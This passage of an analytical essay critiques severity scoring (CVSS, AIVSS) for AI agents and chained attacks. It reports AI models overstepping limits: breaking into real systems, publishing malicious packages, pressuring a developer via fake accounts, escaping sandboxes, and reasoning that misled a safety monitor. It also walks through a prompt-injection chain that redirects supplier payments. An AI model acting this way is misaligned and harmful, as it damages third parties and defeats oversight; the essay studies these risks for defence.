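| Compromised software library | 9.3 Critical | 6.5 | 9.7 Critical |
| Leftover credentials | 8.7 High | 8.0 | 9.7 Critical |
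| Impersonating someone | 7.4 High | 7.5 | 9.3 Critical |
| Failures that spread between agents | 7.1 High | 8.0 | 9.4 Critical |
| Water supply | 6.9 Medium | 7.5 | 9.2 Critical |
| Poisoned memory | 5.8 Medium | 7.5 | 8.9 High |
| Missing logs | 5.3 Medium | 6.5 | 8.3 High |
| Gradual change of the agent's goal | 2.1 Low | 6.5 | 7.1 High |

CVSS rates three of the ten cases Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. Of the 45 possible pairs of cases, 36 fall into different bands under CVSS, but only 21 do under AIVSS. AIVSS was designed to add information about context to CVSS, yet it produces more range compression, at least for anyone who follows OWASP's advice to read only the bands.

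The cause is easier to see if the formula is rearranged. With the default multipliers,

AIVSS = 10 − (10 − CVSS) × (1 − 0.97 × factor sum / 10)

In the ten cases, the uplift leaves each flaw with only 8% to 37% of its original distance from 10, so all the scores end up near the maximum. OWASP expects the uplift to "significantly reshuffle the rank order" of findings, but in its examples the only change is that failures that spread between agents move from just below impersonation to just above it.

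Context changes the score least when the flaw is most severe. A flaw with a CVSS score of 9.4 gets 9.4 in an agent with a factor sum of 0 and 10.0 in an agent with the maximum of 10. A flaw with a CVSS score of 0.1 gets 7.3 if the factor sum is 7.5. If an assessor used the water agent's factors for every flaw found in it, all of them would be rated High or Critical, and a tally of the findings would be nearly useless. OWASP asks for a fresh factor sum for each flaw, so an assessor could rate the factors lower for a trivial flaw. This is awkward because most of the rubric's questions are about the agent and would have the same answer for every flaw.

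The ten cases illustrate serious risks, and all involve agents with high factor sums. A company whose agents are mostly simple assistants would get a wider spread of scores. But the agents that could cause the largest losses are the most likely to have high factor sums, so scores crowd together where a reader most needs to tell findings apart.

### What counts as a strong safeguard

A finding with strong safeguards cannot score more than 10 × 0.67 = 6.7, which is Medium. Partial safeguards cap the score at 8.3, which lowers all seven Critical cases to High. With strong safeguards, the water case scores 6.1, below its original CVSS score.

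It is reasonable to give a well-protected system a lower rating, but one multiplier covers very different safeguards. A hard limit that blocks any payment over $1,000 prevents the large loss, while a filter that catches 999 of every 1,000 malicious emails only makes it rarer. An assessor could call both safeguards strong, and both would reduce the score by a third. If the filter's reduction took the finding below High, a company that reviews only High and Critical findings would never discuss an agent that could still send $50 million to a stranger.

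OWASP justifies the minimum of 0.67 by arguing that no safeguard can remove all the risk from an agent that behaves unpredictably. It calls the value provisional and plans to adjust it when organisations report how well their safeguards work.

Assessors can also choose where to record a safeguard, and this choice changes the score without changing the actual risk. Suppose the water company makes an operator approve every command to the pumps. If the assessor records this under autonomy, that factor drops from 1 to 0 and the score falls from 9.2 to 8.9. If the assessor records it as a strong safeguard instead, the score falls to 6.1. Recording it in both places gives 5.9.

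### Ten ratings in one sum

OWASP's scores are ordinal. It warns that the step from 5.0 to 6.0 does not represent the same real-world difference as the step from 9.0 to 10.0, and it tells users not to average scores across findings because the result would have "no meaningful interpretation".

The formula averages ten factor ratings, each on a three-level scale, by dividing their sum by 10. Stevens's objection applies here too, because nothing shows that moving from "none" to "partial" autonomy adds as much danger as moving from "partial" to "full", or that a full point for opacity adds as much as a full point for tools.

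In the worked cases, equal weights give the same factor sum, 6.5, to the assistant whose goal changes gradually and the agent with the compromised library. The assistant is rated 0 for tools, while the agent is rated 1 because it has broad access to the system it runs on. In the water case, taking away the agent's control of the pumps would lower the tools rating from 1 to 0, and keeping complete records of its decisions would lower the opacity rating from 1 to 0. Either change brings the score down to 8.9. A careful assessor would also lower the CVSS score of an agent that no longer controls any pumps, but the difference between the two changes would then appear in the CVSS score and not in the factors that are supposed to describe the context.

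None of the ten factors measures how much money or how many people are at stake, so AIVSS would still give the same score to the company whose purchasing agent could lose $50,000 and the one whose agent could lose $50 million.

The sum could still be useful if it tracked real losses, but OWASP has not published evidence that it does. For now, it reflects the contributors' judgement about what makes agents dangerous.

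### When to restrict the agent instead of patching

The factors are probably more useful than the score. To rate them, an assessor must write down what the agent can do alone, which tools it has and what it remembers, and an owner can dispute each answer. OWASP also wants a new assessment whenever the agent's architecture changes significantly, such as through new tools, models or memory. Reassessing then would catch much of the authority drift that Dutta and Moharir describe.

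When a finding's uplift is much larger than its CVSS score, OWASP takes this as a sign that the deployment is the main source of danger. AIVSS recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory in such cases instead of concentrating on the flaw. The assistant whose goal gradually changes is one example, with a CVSS score of 2.1 and an uplift of 5.0.

The formula is weak support for this advice, because it guarantees the result. Even if a partial fix reduced the CVSS score to almost zero, the AIVSS score would fall only from 7.1 to 6.3, while a complete fix would remove the finding. A better argument for the advice is that a complete fix is often unavailable. Dutta and Moharir note that, in tests, language models have difficulty separating data from instructions, so the purchasing agent's owner cannot count on a patch that stops the agent from ever obeying a planted email. The owner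 can, however, immediately remove the agent's power to change bank details.

Scoring the same flaw in several contexts can also show an organisation which design to choose. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond the Mandate* for a Google protocol that lets shopping agents make payments. They listed 48 threats across five deployment architectures and used AIVSS to score each threat separately in every architecture where it applied. Eight reached the High band in at least one architecture.

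### A hundred skills on two scales

Hossain and colleagues compared CVSS with their own scale. They tested 78 skills they describe as confirmed malicious and 22 benign ones from the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open agent platform. A language model read each skill's instructions, code and settings and rated it from 0 to 3 on five questions: how easily planted text could hijack it, how sensitive its data was, whether its actions could be undone, how far harm could spread, and how much more dangerous it became alongside other skills. A weighted formula combined the five ratings. The researchers also gave each skill a CVSS 4.0 score, which did not account for how the skill behaved when it ran.

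They emphasise the skills that exposed data or installed unchecked software (the supply-chain cases). These had average CVSS scores of 1.84 and 2.30, both Low, although the five-part assessment marked all of them as suspicious. There were only nine such skills, five of the first kind and four of the second. Hossain and colleagues conclude that CVSS is blind to whether an action can be undone and to the danger of combining skills. Their averages, sorted here by CVSS score, give less support to the first part of that conclusion:

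| Type of malicious skill | Skills | CVSS | Cannot be undone (0–3) | Spread of harm (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 9 | 4.54 | 2.11 | 2.00 |
| Command injection | 27 | 4.16 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Privilege abuse | 4 | 4.08 | 2.00 | 1.75 |
| Prompt injection | 19 | 3.57 | 1.79 | 1.32 |
| Unsafe file operations | 10 | 2.62 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 2.30 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Data exposure | 5 | 1.84 | 1.40 | 1.00 |

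Ranking the seven types by their ratings for actions that cannot be undone gives the same order as CVSS, apart from one tie. On this measure, the two scales differ much more in their labels than in their rankings. The labels also differ more than the study suggests, because prompt injection and unsafe file operations have average CVSS scores in the Low band too. In all, 38 of the 78 malicious skills belong to types whose average CVSS score is Low.

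A "low" CVSS rating and a "suspicious" label also measure different things. The five-part assessment marked every malicious skill and no benign ones as at least suspicious, so its label is mainly useful for deciding which skills to keep out of a marketplace. CVSS estimates how severe a flaw is. A malicious skill can easily do little damage, and a marketplace would still want to ban it.

The results depend heavily on which model does the rating. When Hossain and colleagues had four models judge the same set of skills, the models flagged 95%, 78%, 43% and 35% of the skills as vulnerable, and their average CVSS scores ranged from 0.59 to 5.86. The comparison also depends on adding and averaging ordinal ratings, as AIVSS does.

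### Two formulas for thirteen agents

Even when people agree on the context, the choice of formula can change the label. AgentRiskBOM is a structured inventory of what an agent can access, remember, change and delegate. Dutta and Moharir filled it in for 13 open-source agents and gave each a risk score out of 100 based on six inputs: autonomy, the most dangerous tool, data sensitivity, exposure to outside systems, memory and weak oversight. They then scored the agents again with a formula that adds or subtracts penalties using different weights.

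The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean an identical order. With only 13 agents, this estimate is rough, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The formulas gave the same label, out of five, to six of the 13 agents (46%). Both scores used the same judgments of each agent, so the disagreement came entirely from the arithmetic and the cutoffs between labels.

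The first formula also weakens a warning that is clear from its inputs. Seven of the 13 agents combined considerable autonomy with powerful tools, which Dutta and Moharir call the high-risk quadrant. Only one agent scored high enough for the High label, and none was Critical. So at least six agents in the high-risk quadrant got a label below High once the formula included the other inputs.

Dutta and Moharir therefore recommend using the score to decide which agents to review first and to notice changes, and say that human reviewers need to calibrate the labels. The inventory seems better suited than the score to noticing changes. In a separate test, the researchers made 33 changes to the agents' declared set-ups, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and a program that compared the old and new inventories identified every one. The test was easy because the program read the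 same fields that the researchers had altered, but it shows that an owner can detect such changes without any weights.

### Sixty harmless tools

Adding up ratings causes a particular problem when the things being added are tools. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, who write about banks, argue that the power to place trades is a different kind of risk from the power to look things up. They give each tool a weight according to what it can do:

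| Kind of tool | Weight |
|---|---|
| Reads internal data | 0.5 |
| Reads outside data | 1.0 |
| Makes changes that someone can reverse | 2.5 |
| Makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer | 5.0 |

The simplest score multiplies the agent's possible impact (1 to 10) by its autonomy (1 to 5) and adds the weights of all its tools. A read-only tool such as a dashboard has a weight of 0.5, so ten of them add as much as one tool that can wire money out of the bank. One of the 17 agents in the simulated bank only indexes logs and documents. Its impact is 2 and its autonomy is 1, but it has 60 read-only tools, so it scores 2 + 60 × 0.5 = 32. An agent in the same bank that raises alerts when traders exceed their limits scores 30.5.

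Narayanan and Nagaraj fix this by capping the tool total at 20 and reducing its share of the score:

Risk score = 0.6 × impact × autonomy + 0.4 × capped tool total

The indexer now scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2, well below the 15.2 it would need to leave the lowest of the three risk tiers. Tools can add at most 8 points, so an agent can't leave that tier, however many tools it has, unless its other ratings are high enough.

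The repaired score is still a weighted sum of ratings, and harmless tools can still outweigh a dangerous one within a tier. Suppose another agent's only tool makes wire transfers. Its impact is 9, but its autonomy is 1 because a person must approve every payment. It scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 5 = 7.4, less than the indexer. That ranking is justified only if the person checks each payment before approving it. The cap also makes 40 read-only tools count the same as four that can wire money, since both reach the limit of 20.

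Dutta and Moharir's inventory lists every tool, but their risk score counts only the most dangerous one. Adding 60 more dashboards would therefore leave the tool rating unchanged, while adding one wire-transfer tool would raise it. The drawback is that an agent with one dangerous tool gets the same tool rating as an agent with ten.

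## How a model's capability changes what a failure can do

A list of an agent's tools doesn't show how well its model can use them. The purchasing agent could keep the same mailbox, supplier database and payment tool for two years while its owner upgrades the model three times. Attackers will also get better models in that time, which makes known flaws easier to exploit. Upgrading the agent's own model usually makes failures rarer, but it can also make each one more damaging.

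### Failure rate times loss per failure

The expected loss from each task is the failure rate multiplied by the average loss per failure. Better attackers push the failure rate up. Upgrading the agent's own model tends to push the failure rate down and the loss per failure up, so the net effect depends on which changes more. With invented figures for 10,000 tasks, the purchasing agent might develop like this:

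| | Older model | Newer model | Newer model, higher payment limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Average loss per failure | $1,000 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected total loss | $100,000 | $50,000 | $500,000 |

An owner upgrades an agent that makes payments to a newer model, which fails a tenth as often. But when a forged email misleads the older model, it often gets stuck halfway, while the newer one finishes the task, so the average loss per failure is five times as large. The upgrade is still worthwhile because the total loss halves. The owner then sees how few mistakes the agent makes and raises its payment limit. The agent now loses five times as much in total as with the older model, while a chart of failures still shows 90% fewer of them.

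Risk rises whenever the loss per failure grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. In this example, risk rises if the loss per failure grows more than tenfold.

According to *How we contain Claude across products*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do "only grows" with capability and access. The company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. Anthropic adds that better-behaved models aren't necessarily less risky, because capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions. It gives no figures for the loss per failure, so an outsider can't tell whether the lower likelihood of failure outweighs the greater potential damage.

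### Ratings that go out of date

FIRST designed the base metrics of CVSS to describe features of a flaw that stay constant over time. Ease of attack doesn't fully meet that description, because it depends partly on the tools attackers have. In version 3.1, for example, the purchasing agent's email flaw is rated Low if the auditor considers the attack complex and Medium otherwise. If an attacker has a model that can write and revise hundreds of emails overnight, Medium is the more reasonable rating, even though the agent has not changed.

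The success rate of attacks on a model depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. On one benchmark of prompt injection, Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, and 5% to 6% of the time, or 50 or more times as often, when the attacker had 100 attempts and could adapt.

Version 4.0's threat metric can reflect such changes, but only after public evidence of an attack appears and somebody updates the rating. AIVSS's default threat multiplier avoids this delay.

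Models have become very good at finding flaws. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model for security work, rediscovered 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 rediscovered 81.3% with its safeguards switched off. The number of flaws missed was about 342 for Opus 5.5 and about 190 for Mythos 5.2, so anyone relying on a flaw being hard to find lost almost half of that protection between the two models.

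The test is a limited measure of danger because the flaws were already public, so some may have been in the models' training data, and because finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. An incident at OpenAI is more direct evidence of exploitation. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, reports that during an internal test, OpenAI's models used previously unknown flaws to escape a sealed environment and break into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack involved 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

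Defenders can use the same ability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) described an earlier Mythos model and a project to secure critical software with it. Anthropic's product page *Defense at the pace threats now demand* credits that model with 271 extra fixes in one monthly Firefox release, more than 20 times the usual number. Firefox presumably became safer that month, though a count of its known flaws would have looked alarming. According to Pogorelec, a Mozilla engineer told Anthropic that each round of scanning left fewer and subtler bugs. Even so, Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures.

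Better models make a flaw more dangerous while it remains unpatched, but they also help people find and patch it sooner. Old ratings are therefore most misleading for flaws that are slow or impossible to patch, such as the purchasing agent's tendency to obey emails. Anthropic also restricts who can use its models for attacks. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but customers must apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. This delays attackers until they get a comparable model without such restrictions.

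### Four incidents, and what the number leaves out

The most detailed evidence on what a capable agent does when it goes wrong comes from tests that were set up incorrectly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were asked to retrieve a piece of secret data from a fictional target. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They also ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that released models have.

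| Model | What it did to real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Took control of another organisation's machine and read one person's data | It used up its budget |
| Opus 4.7, in four runs | Downloaded a company's user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| Internal research model | Broke into accounts unrelated to the test | The model recognised that the target was real and stopped |
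| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |

In July, Anthropic called the first three cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as part of a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. It found biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 saw the evidence from its run one piece at a time, they classed 79% of it as coming from real systems, whereas the model had done so about 1% of the time during the run.

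More reassuringly, the assessment found that all the models stuck to their assigned task, worked alone and did not try to hide what they did. The Opus 4.6 version repeatedly tried to abandon the task, but faulty test software prevented it from doing so. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four cases.

Capability made the Mythos 5 case worse in at least two ways. The model persisted through almost 1,900 actions, most of them to get the package published, and a weaker model would probably have failed to publish it. Its written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors into treating everything as simulated, so the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Without access to that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

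The total of four incidents depends heavily on what Anthropic searched and how it counted. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents from a review of 141,006 test runs. The fourth was in transcripts that review had missed. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs, so counting by run would give a total of seven.

The total also excludes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).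 Including those nine runs would bring the total to 16.

Even an agreed count would leave out how much worse the same incidents could have been. Anthropic believes all 15 systems that installed the Mythos 5 package belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to inspect them. The package was gone within an hour. If hospitals had installed it first, it would still count as one incident. It was also partly luck that the research model stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped again only about 5.5% of the time.

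Dividing four by 481 million doesn't give a useful failure rate either, since most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access. Anthropic therefore built simulated versions of the situation, where the model could only solve the task by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8, 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. These rates are probably higher than in real use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Like an attack success rate, they also don't reflect the size of the harm, so faking an identity counted as much as breaking into another organisation's system.

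When Anthropic launched Mythos 5, it described the model's overall level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to Opus 4.8's. That may have been accurate for the situations it tested. But Anthropic concedes that its checks before release gave no warning of anything this severe, because it had never run a hacking exercise with conflicting signs about whether it was real and no permitted solution. A statistical bound on unseen failures would not have helped, since it covers only the kinds of situation that testers include.

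### The fall in sandbox escapes

Newer Claude models do much better. One of Anthropic's tests puts a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox and records whether it uses credentials or files from outside. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, gives the results for more than 1,800 scenarios:

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside material |
|---|---|
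| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The drop from about 700 scenarios to fewer than 60 is real progress. It is far too large to be chance, and Anthropic achieved it while making the model more capable. The gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is only about four scenarios, which is too small to show that either model is safer than the other.

However, the rates don't measure damage. A scenario counts the same whether the model reads a harmless file or uses an administrator's password. For Mythos 5.2 to be as risky as Mythos 5 in these scenarios, it would have to do about 12.6 times as much damage (39 divided by 3.1) each time it used outside material. That seems unlikely for two models released in the same year, so the risk in such situations has probably fallen too. But this is a guess about the damage per failure, which the test didn't measure.

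Comparisons between weaker and stronger models are less reliable. In a separate set of simulated coding tasks, Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.6, an older and less capable model, tried to cross the sandbox boundary in 70% of runs, compared with 59% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 would be riskier if its average attempt did 1.2 times as much damage as Sonnet 4.6's. That is easy to believe, because Mythos 5 kept up an attack for almost 1,900 actions.

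Results also depend on how a failure is defined. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes another Anthropic test, in which models do routine work in weakened sandboxes with something useful placed just outside. The test counts reaching outside separately from misusing what is there. Faisal reports that the newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios but misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%. Mythos 5 reached outside in 25.8% of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%. In the simulated coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 had never tried to cross the boundary.

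Recording misuse separately is an improvement, because it distinguishes a model that looks around from one that takes something, but it still records only whether misuse occurred. O'Rahilly and Kaviani themselves warn that more capable models can do more serious things once they are outside the sandbox. The test also found an easy way to reduce the problem. Plainly describing the sandbox and its rules in the model's instructions cut the rate of reaching outside by 68% to 96%, according to Faisal.

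### When a model suspects a test

A model that suspects it is in a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an audit in which investigators used tools that partly read a model's internal state. The investigators judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

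For a rough estimate, suppose Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, as it did in the audit, and never used outside material when it did. Its rate in the other 57% would then be 3.1 / 0.57, or about 5.4%, which is still far below 39%. To hide a true rate of 39%, suspicion would need to have stopped the model from using outside material in about 92% of the scenarios. That can't be ruled out, since bait outside a weak sandbox may look more like a test than the audit's scenarios did, but suspicion probably accounts for only part of the decline.

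Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's reconstructions of the hacking incidents, every run with severe harm involved a model that treated its surroundings, or the people in them, as fake. A model that expects a test of its honesty has a reason to behave well, but one that thinks it is in a hacking exercise may believe it is harming no one. Measured rates of bad behaviour could therefore be lower or higher than the rates in real use. XenoSpectrum reports that the UK institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of being tested. The evidence supports the direction of the trend better than any particular percentage.

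### Capability thresholds

AI companies also use ordered levels to rate what their models could do. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers help with known weapons, and the higher one, CB-2, covers help with novel ones.

Such thresholds avoid some of the faults of severity bands. CB-2 refers to a particular kind of catastrophe, whereas "High" can describe a crash or a theft. Nobody adds thresholds up, so a long list of small improvements can't outweigh crossing one. Thresholds also concern the damage a model could help to do, which a failure rate doesn't measure.

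The borders between capability levels are no clearer, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes an exercise in which teams of experts worked on biology problems with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same results without the model, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked what result would have triggered the threshold and doubted that this method would catch a sudden jump in advance. The estimate nearly doubled from one model to the other while the level stayed the same, which is another example of range compression.

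The levels can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists revised thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research, so "not reached" may mean different things before and after the revision. For misalignment, the report instead uses ordinary risk words and describes the expected harm as "low".

A threshold is easier to understand than a severity band because it refers to a specific harm, but it doesn't help with harms that nobody has specified. A model can be well below every weapons threshold and still be able to send $50 million to the wrong supplier.

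## How small flaws combine into large harms

No single flaw in the purchasing agent would send money to the wrong supplier. Three of them together would, and the audit rated two of those Medium and one Low. Security specialists call this a chain, meaning a sequence of flaws or actions that together cause a harm none would cause alone. An outsider could use it as follows:

1. The outsider poses as a supplier and emails the agent a new bank account number, and the agent obeys (Medium).
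2. The agent changes the supplier's bank details without asking anyone to confirm (Medium).
3. A notice about the change goes to a mailbox nobody reads (Low).

The agent then pays the supplier's next invoice on time, into the outsider's account. Everything after the email is the agent's ordinary work, so nothing crashes and no error appears.

The Low finding largely determines how much money the company loses. Suppose the supplier bills $50,000 a week. If an employee read the notices every day, the company would probably lose one payment at most. If it learned of the theft only when the supplier complained after eight weeks, it would lose $400,000. The crash, the only High finding, might stop purchasing for a few days. A team that worked through the findings in order of severity would fix the crash first and might never get to the mailbox.

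### Scoring a chain with CVSS

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) tells raters to count only the damage they are confident an attacker can do. One of its examples is a web server that reveals the administrator's password to anyone who sends the right request. The rater should record only a loss of confidentiality, because the attacker may have nowhere to use the password. The rule is sensible, since a rater who speculated could connect almost any flaw to a catastrophe. But it means that someone else has to work out what harm the flaws could do in combination.

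The guide explains how to score a chain of flaws, although it calls this guidance and "not a formal metric". The analyst has to identify which flaws combine, and should list their separate scores beside the chain's score. The chain's score uses the least restrictive ratings for ease of attack and the most damaging ratings for impact. In the guide's example, one flaw lets a remote attacker run code on a computer but do little damage, and another lets anyone with a local account do serious damage. The chain is therefore scored as a flaw that lets a remote attacker do serious damage.

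FIRST gives similar advice for version 3.1, which is easier to calculate. One reasonable set of ratings for the purchasing agent is:

| Finding | What the attacker needs beforehand | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys emailed instructions | Nothing | Integrity, low | 5.3 Medium |
| Changes bank details unconfirmed | An account that can instruct the agent | Integrity, high | 6.5 Medium |
| Nobody reads the notices | Control of the supplier records | Integrity, low | 2.7 Low |
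| **The three as a chain** | Nothing | Integrity, high | **7.5 High** |
| Crash | Nothing | Availability, high | 7.5 High |

The chain moves up to High, but that only ties it with the crash. The method can't do much better because it copies the impact from one of the separate findings, and none of them includes damage to the payment system. Recording that damage as a change of scope would raise the score to 8.6, which is still High. The unread mailbox doesn't affect the chain's score because CVSS doesn't measure how long an attack goes unnoticed.

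Rescoring the chain would also do little to help the finance director. If the auditor added the chain to the summary as an extra finding, the counts would change from 0, 1, 3 and 6 to 0, 2, 3 and 6.

Even this much rescoring is probably rare. The findings often come from different sources. A scanner might find the missing confirmation, and a human tester might find the email flaw. The unread mailbox is a fault in office routine, which many auditors would not score with CVSS. When the flaws are in different companies' products, each company publishes an advisory about its own. Nothing in the scoring process prompts anyone to compare the findings, and even ten findings make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three to check.

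### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows how flaws connect. Each point is something the attacker has gained, such as a password or the ability to give an agent instructions, and each arrow is a step that some flaw makes possible. Harms are end points, so the analyst can check whether any route leads from the attacker's starting point to a harm.

For the purchasing agent, one route runs from "can send an email" to "can instruct the agent", then to "can change bank details", and finally to "receives the payments". A dishonest employee who already gives the agent orders would start at the second step. Requiring confirmation would stop both attackers, while teaching the agent to ignore emailed instructions would stop only the outsider. The two flaws have the same severity label, so the graph is needed to see that requiring confirmation is the more valuable repair.

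The main limit of attack graphs is the number of paths. Ten findings can be arranged in almost ten million sequences of two or more, if each finding appears at most once. Most of these are nonsense, but a person or a program has to rule them out. In *DREAM*, Lu, Gu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that builds attacks on agents from a library of 1,986 single steps, which allows about 31 quadrillion sequences of five. They call an exhaustive search infeasible and use rules of thumb to pick promising steps, so a search that finds no chain doesn't prove that none exists.

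Finding out whether a harm can be reached takes much less work than listing every route to it, because the analyst can work backwards from the harm and ignore steps that don't lead there. But the answer is only as reliable as the arrows, which represent possible steps. For ordinary software, an arrow often rests on a fact, such as that a server runs a version with a known bug. For an agent, it may represent a step that works one time in twenty. People can also instruct agents in plain language, so the list of possible steps has no obvious end.

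### How success multiplies

A graph shows that a chain is possible, but how likely it is depends on how often the attacker succeeds at each step. If a chain has n steps, and each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ. For a chain of eight steps that ends in a $5 million loss:

| Success at each step | Success of the whole chain | Expected loss per attempt |
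|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | $20,000 |
| 80% | 17% | $840,000 |
| 90% | 43% | $2.2 million |
| 95% | 66% | $3.3 million |

Raising the attacker's success rate at each step from 50% to 90% less than doubles it, but makes the chain 110 times as likely to succeed. The severity ratings need not change, because CVSS has only two values for attack complexity, and a rater who chose "low" for a step that works half the time would choose it again for one that works nine times in ten. A modest gain in a model's skill can therefore make a chain that had a negligible chance of success likely to succeed, without changing the rating of any finding.

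The same arithmetic helps defenders. An attacker who succeeds 90% of the time at each of eight steps has a 43% chance of completing the chain. If the company makes the eighth step so hard that only 10% of attempts at it succeed, that chance falls to about 5%. This works only if the attacker has no way around the hard step.

The steps of a real attack are seldom independent. An attacker who is good at one step is probably good at the next, so long chains succeed more often than the formula suggests. Suppose half of all attackers succeed at every step and the other half succeed at 60% of steps. The average success rate per step is 80%, but 51% of eight-step attacks succeed, compared with 17% if the steps were independent. An average can also make a chain look more likely to succeed than it is. If seven steps always work and one works 1% of the time, the average success rate per step is about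 88%, but the chain succeeds only 1% of the time.

The purchasing chain is an extreme case of dependence. The missing confirmation and the unread mailbox are already in place, so once the agent obeys the email, the rest of the chain follows. If planted emails work half the time, the chain also works half the time. Treating it as three independent steps at 50% each would wrongly give 12.5%.

Attackers can often retry a failed step. With up to three tries at each step, a 50% chance of success rises to 87.5%, and the chance of completing an eight-step chain rises from 0.4% to 34%. Retrying doesn't help if the same obstacle blocks every attempt, but a model that runs overnight can vary its approach.

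Detection makes retrying less effective, because each try is another chance to get caught. If each try carries a 10% risk that someone notices and stops the attack, the 34% drops to about 9%. This is another reason the mailbox's Low rating is misleading. An unread warning does no harm by itself, but it removes the attacker's risk of getting caught, which would otherwise build up over a long attack.

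### Chained attacks on agents

The best direct evidence about agents comes from Lu and colleagues, who tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 349 simulated environments. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the 12, also played the attacker. It chose one step at a time, kept a record of everything it learned, and backed up to try something else when a step failed. For example, it could learn a customer's ID in one environment and use it for fraud in another. The researchers aimed for equal numbers of attacks with one, two, three, four and five steps. If a long attack failed, they recorded the longest part that worked.

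Longer attacks had much higher severity scores. The average for successful attacks rose from about 1.5 for a single step to more than 10 for five steps. Some of this rise comes from the scoring method, which appears to add up the points for each step in a chain. But five steps worth 1.5 points each would total only 7.5, so the later steps in long chains were probably more harmful than a typical single-step attack. A language model judged whether each step had succeeded, and the points for each type of step came from earlier automated tests, so the scores don't measure real losses.

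According to the study's summary, over 68% of long-chain attacks got past the agents' defences, but Lu and colleagues define attack success rate as the share of individual steps that succeed. If each step independently had a 68% chance of success, a five-step attack would succeed only 15% of the time. Attackers succeeded at 24% of steps against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83% against Qwen3-235B, the weakest model on this measure. Over five independent steps, those rates would become 0.08% and 39%. These are poor forecasts because attackers can learn and backtrack, but they show how much a per-step rate can understate the relative difference between two agents.

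Lu and colleagues also gave each model an overall defence score for its performance across all the attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 67.3, while most models scored between 37 and 48. But the five-step attacks that succeeded against Claude had an average severity of 14.4, the highest of any model. A buyer who saw only the defence score would not know how severe this agent's rare failures were.

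Lu and colleagues suspect that a more capable agent does more damage once an attacker controls it. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. They appear to have run about 100 attacks per model and aimed for five steps in a fifth of them, so at most about 20 could have reached that length, and probably far fewer did against Claude. The few attacks that got through a strong defence may also have been unusually good.

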